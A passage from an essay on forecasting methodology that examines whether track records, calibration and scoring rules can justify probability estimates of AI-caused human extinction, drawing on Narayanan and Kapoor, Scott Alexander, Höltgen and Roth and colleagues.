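Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G answer different questions, so luck in the questions matters far more than this tiny advantage. The variance of each forecaster's score is 0.25 per question, so the variance of the difference between their averages is 0.5/N after N questions each. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected advantage is 1.645 standard errors, which requires

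$$N = \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.5}{0.000025^2} \approx 2\ \text{billion}$$

Their hundred million comes from a formula that leaves out the constants, so on their own assumptions it is about twenty times too low.

But an evaluator would normally compare F and G on the same questions. Their scores are then identical on 99% of the questions, and the variance of the difference falls from 0.5 to about 0.000025 per question. The number of questions needed falls to 1.645²/0.000025, or about 110,000.

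| Questions needed for a 95% chance that F is ahead | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 2 billion | 110,000 |
| Brier score | 2 trillion | 80,000 |

These figures are rough because only about five of the events that separate F from G would happen in 110,000 questions. If the evaluator asked only about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 questions would be enough. A larger exaggeration is easier to detect. If G gives 1% to 300 independent events that each have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen. If his forecasts were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call this kind of error undetectable.

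Their conclusion still holds for any record that exists. XPT had 172 questions, many of which shared causes. F also could not exist, since nobody knows the true probabilities. If F's other forecasts were each off by a tenth of a percentage point, those errors would worsen F's expected Brier score more than never going below 1% worsens G's, so G would have the better expected score however many questions they answered. Real forecasters make much larger errors than that on ordinary questions, so their overall scores are almost no evidence of how they handle tiny probabilities.

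A separate test on 300 rare events would avoid this problem, but it could only use events that resolve within a few years, such as plane crashes or disease outbreaks. Someone who exaggerates those risks may not exaggerate the risk from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a forecaster who is unsure of her estimate has a reason to choose a number near the top of her range. If she thinks one in a million and 1% are equally likely to be the right estimate, her best answer is their average, about 0.5%. Although this is much closer to 1% than to one in a million, it accurately reflects her uncertainty, and stating it gives her the best expected score under any proper scoring rule.

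### What a good forecaster's number is worth

Defenders of these forecasts reply that without numbers, forecasters have to use words such as "unlikely", which people understand very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor make a verbal forecast about the same unprecedented event when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A commenter asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can forecast the risk. Numbers can also cause confusion. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

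Another argument is that a changing forecast helps people follow a developing situation. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while some newspapers were still predicting no invasion. The invasion began on 24 February. This example supports forecasting wars, which have precedents and produce relevant news every day. The invasion also confirmed that the forecast had moved in the right direction, but nothing comparable can confirm an increase in the estimated risk of extinction until it is too late.

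Precise numbers at least make contradictions easier to find. One defender imagines a person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, and who would raise it to one in a thousand if AI helped someone shut down the US power grid for a day. She gives that attack a 1% chance. The chance that the attack happens and catastrophe follows is then 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her estimate of the total risk. At least one of her three numbers must be wrong. The defender meant the example to show how numbers clarify a disagreement, and the mistake in it supports that point, because nobody would have noticed it if she had called the risk "negligible".

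The blogger Scott Alexander argues more broadly in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that a forecast of an unrepeatable event can reasonably be called a probability if it has certain useful properties. His example is the Samotsvety group's forecast that President Biden has a 17% chance of being impeached. About 17% of the events to which the group gives a 17% chance do happen. Other good forecasters would arrive at a similar number, and it rises and falls sensibly with the news. An oil company that used the group's forecasts to make decisions would also do better over the long run than one that used random numbers.

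This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that probabilities for unique events are meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander about that, but they dispute how far the argument extends. Those useful properties all depend on the group's other forecasts, so the reference class is in effect the set of questions to which the group has given about 17%. Impeachment fits easily in that set because the group has forecast plenty of politics. Alexander then gives his own probabilities, 66% for people landing on Mars before 2050 and 20% for AI destroying humanity before 2100, and asks readers to treat them in exactly the same way. But there is no comparable set of resolved forecasts for AI destroying humanity. He accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but maintains that a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. That may be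 true, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to adopt the opinion.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the counterexample of a forecaster who has been very accurate about elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Hardly anyone would believe her, because this question is too different from the ones on which she earned her record.

### Calibration belongs to a set of forecasts

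Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and then turns those features into a number. For example, doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. They presumably treated her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up how often such women developed the disease. Doctors who took other facts into account could have given her a different number.

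Höltgen thinks that even gambling odds work this way. The usual odds in roulette treat the wheel as perfectly symmetrical and ignore the ball's motion. In the 1960s the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the results better, and used it successfully in casinos. The usual odds seem like facts about the wheel only because they are so hard to improve on.

On this account, no single event has a true probability. We can instead check whether a forecaster's method is calibrated on a finite set of events, which for Höltgen means that her probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. He illustrates why this is useful with a person who decides each day whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day causes her 1 unit of annoyance, and getting wet without it causes 3, so she should take it whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts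 are calibrated both on the days above 25% and on the days below it, she can work out in advance exactly how much annoyance this rule will cause her in total. If they are also calibrated at each stated probability, so that it rains on 10% of the days given a 10% chance and so on, no other cut-off would cause her less annoyance.

The calculation works because she faces many similar decisions and cares only about the total. A government deciding how to respond to the risk of extinction faces one decision, with stakes unlike those of any other. Höltgen thinks we can't expect calibration on a very small set of grave decisions, and suggests that being more averse to risk may be sensible in such cases.

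He also proves a result about when a past record is a good guide. Suppose a forecaster has answered a large set of questions, and her probabilities are on average 20 percentage points too high. We draw d of the questions at random and check only those. For any ε, the share of possible samples in which her average error is at least ε lower than it is in the whole set is at most

$$e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

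To seem less than 5 points too high, she needs a sample that flatters her by more than 15 points, so ε is 0.15.

| Questions in the sample | Largest possible share of samples that look this good |
|---|---|
| 20 | 80% |
| 38 | 65% |
| 200 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.4% |

A good record on 200 questions is therefore reasonable evidence that she is well calibrated on the whole set. With 20 questions, or the 38 that XPT has resolved, the bound guarantees almost nothing. The bound is cautious because it has to cover every possible set of forecasts. If all her forecasts were 70% and half the events happened, only about 6% of random samples of 20 would produce such a good record. So even a short record can be informative if we sample the questions at random and know more about the forecasts.

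The more serious difficulty is that the argument depends on the sample being random and coming from a population that includes the questions we care about. Höltgen states that the argument applies only to sets that we can think of as coming from the same population, and that this depends on having reason to believe the sample is unbiased. The questions in a track record are those that someone thought to ask and that have already resolved, so they are not a random sample of everything that might happen by 2100.

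Random sampling wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because the result concerns an average. Suppose ten questions in a set of 1,000 are about unprecedented events. A forecaster who is 50 percentage points too high on those ten and correct on average for the rest has an average error of half a point. Her record would look excellent in almost any sample, despite her large errors on unprecedented events.

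Höltgen says the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because people can choose a method that is likely to be calibrated on the events they care about. This is good advice for rain or breast cancer, but nobody has a set of events on which to compare methods for forecasting AI extinction. He describes this kind of deep uncertainty as the absence of a trusted prediction method, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of extinction forecasts. However, he thinks good calibration in the past always provides some reason, however small, to take a forecaster's next forecast seriously.

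### When two forecasters must come to agree

Evidence might bring two forecasters into agreement even if we can't tell which of them is right. Roth and colleagues' method does this for two statistical models by testing them on the cases where they disagree and correcting whichever is wrong.

The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. If α is roughly the share of cases on which we will tolerate disagreement, ε is the size of disagreement that counts, and δ is the chance of failure we accept, the number of cases needed is of the order of

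$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha^3\varepsilon^2}$$

With α and ε both at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, this comes to about 300,000 cases, ignoring constants and some smaller factors. An insurer or a hospital system could collect that many. The corrections also need cases that neither party used to build its model.

Even then, the method guarantees only that the forecasters will agree, and they could still be wrong. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began. No record of the weather could distinguish the two worlds, so two forecasters could settle on 50% in either. If a third forecaster then did better than 50% on new days, the first two would have to accept that their model was wrong, but such a forecaster may never appear.

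Models that agree on nearly all cases still differ on a few. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey whose case is one of these. Their method can't determine his probability. They suggest that because such people are rare, an institution can give each one extra attention, for example by asking a panel of experts or by using whichever prediction is more favorable to that person.

The median AI expert and the median superforecaster in XPT put the probability of human extinction from AI at 3% and 0.38%, respectively. To make them agree by this method, we would need many cases in which people built very powerful AI, and a count of how many ended in extinction. We have none, and the only case we will ever observe is in Kasey's position. The participants also disagreed about questions that have since resolved, such as the benchmark scores, and the results give the superforecasters a reason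 to raise their forecasts of AI progress. But those results are few and had largely the same cause, so they fall far short of the number of cases that would force anyone to agree.

### How far a good record reaches

A simple calculation shows how the value of a record depends on the new question. Suppose a forecaster is known to be calibrated on her past questions and now gives some event a probability of q. A user thinks there is a chance w that the new question is of the same kind as the old ones. If it isn't, he ignores her number and uses his own starting estimate, b. His probability is then

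$$wq + (1-w)b$$

Suppose a reader averages a forecaster's estimate with his own, giving hers a weight w that depends on how similar the question is to those in her track record. If she gives 30% to a high score on a new benchmark and his own estimate is 5%, a w of 90% gives 27.5% and a w of 80% gives 25%, so he doesn't have to judge the similarity very precisely. But if she gives AI extinction 12% and his own estimate is 0.01%, a w of 1% gives 0.13% and a w of 10% gives 1.2%. Here the answer depends almost entirely on w, and he can't determine w from her record.

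The easiest case is a forecast of an indicator's value next quarter by someone who has predicted the same indicator many times. The user can count how often the forecaster's past ranges contained the actual value and expect the next range to be about as reliable, unless something has recently changed the pace of progress.

A good record of forecasting other benchmarks supports a forecast about a new one, though with more allowance for error. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that skill in predicting some AI milestones is evidence of skill in predicting others, and that governments can reasonably use such forecasts when less is at stake, for example to prepare for economic disruption. But they worry that questions about milestones are often too easy to be useful. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 people had given a combined 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and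 Kapoor agreed with the 96%, because the question defined parity by scores in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they didn't think a policymaker would learn much from a machine passing those exams. A forecaster's success on questions like this one is evidence that she can predict exam results.

An automated coder is also unprecedented, but a forecaster can divide the question into parts, and her record covers some of them. If she has predicted METR's time horizon well for several years, the user has reason to trust her date for when it will reach one working year. Her record isn't evidence about whether a system with that horizon could take over a company's programming, because no such system has been tested yet. He should treat that part as her opinion and ask how much the date would change if she were wrong about it. He will probably learn the answer within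 a few years, which will improve his estimate of how far her skill extends.

A forecaster can divide the probability of extinction in the same way, but the part that a track record covers matters less. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 40% chance to superhuman AI by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction if it arrives, for a total of 0.4%. The user might conclude from her record on AI benchmarks that she underestimates progress. But even if he raised the 40% to 100%, the total would only reach 1%, which is still a third of the median expert's estimate. The rest of her disagreement with the experts is about what superhuman AI would do, and no resolved question has tested that.
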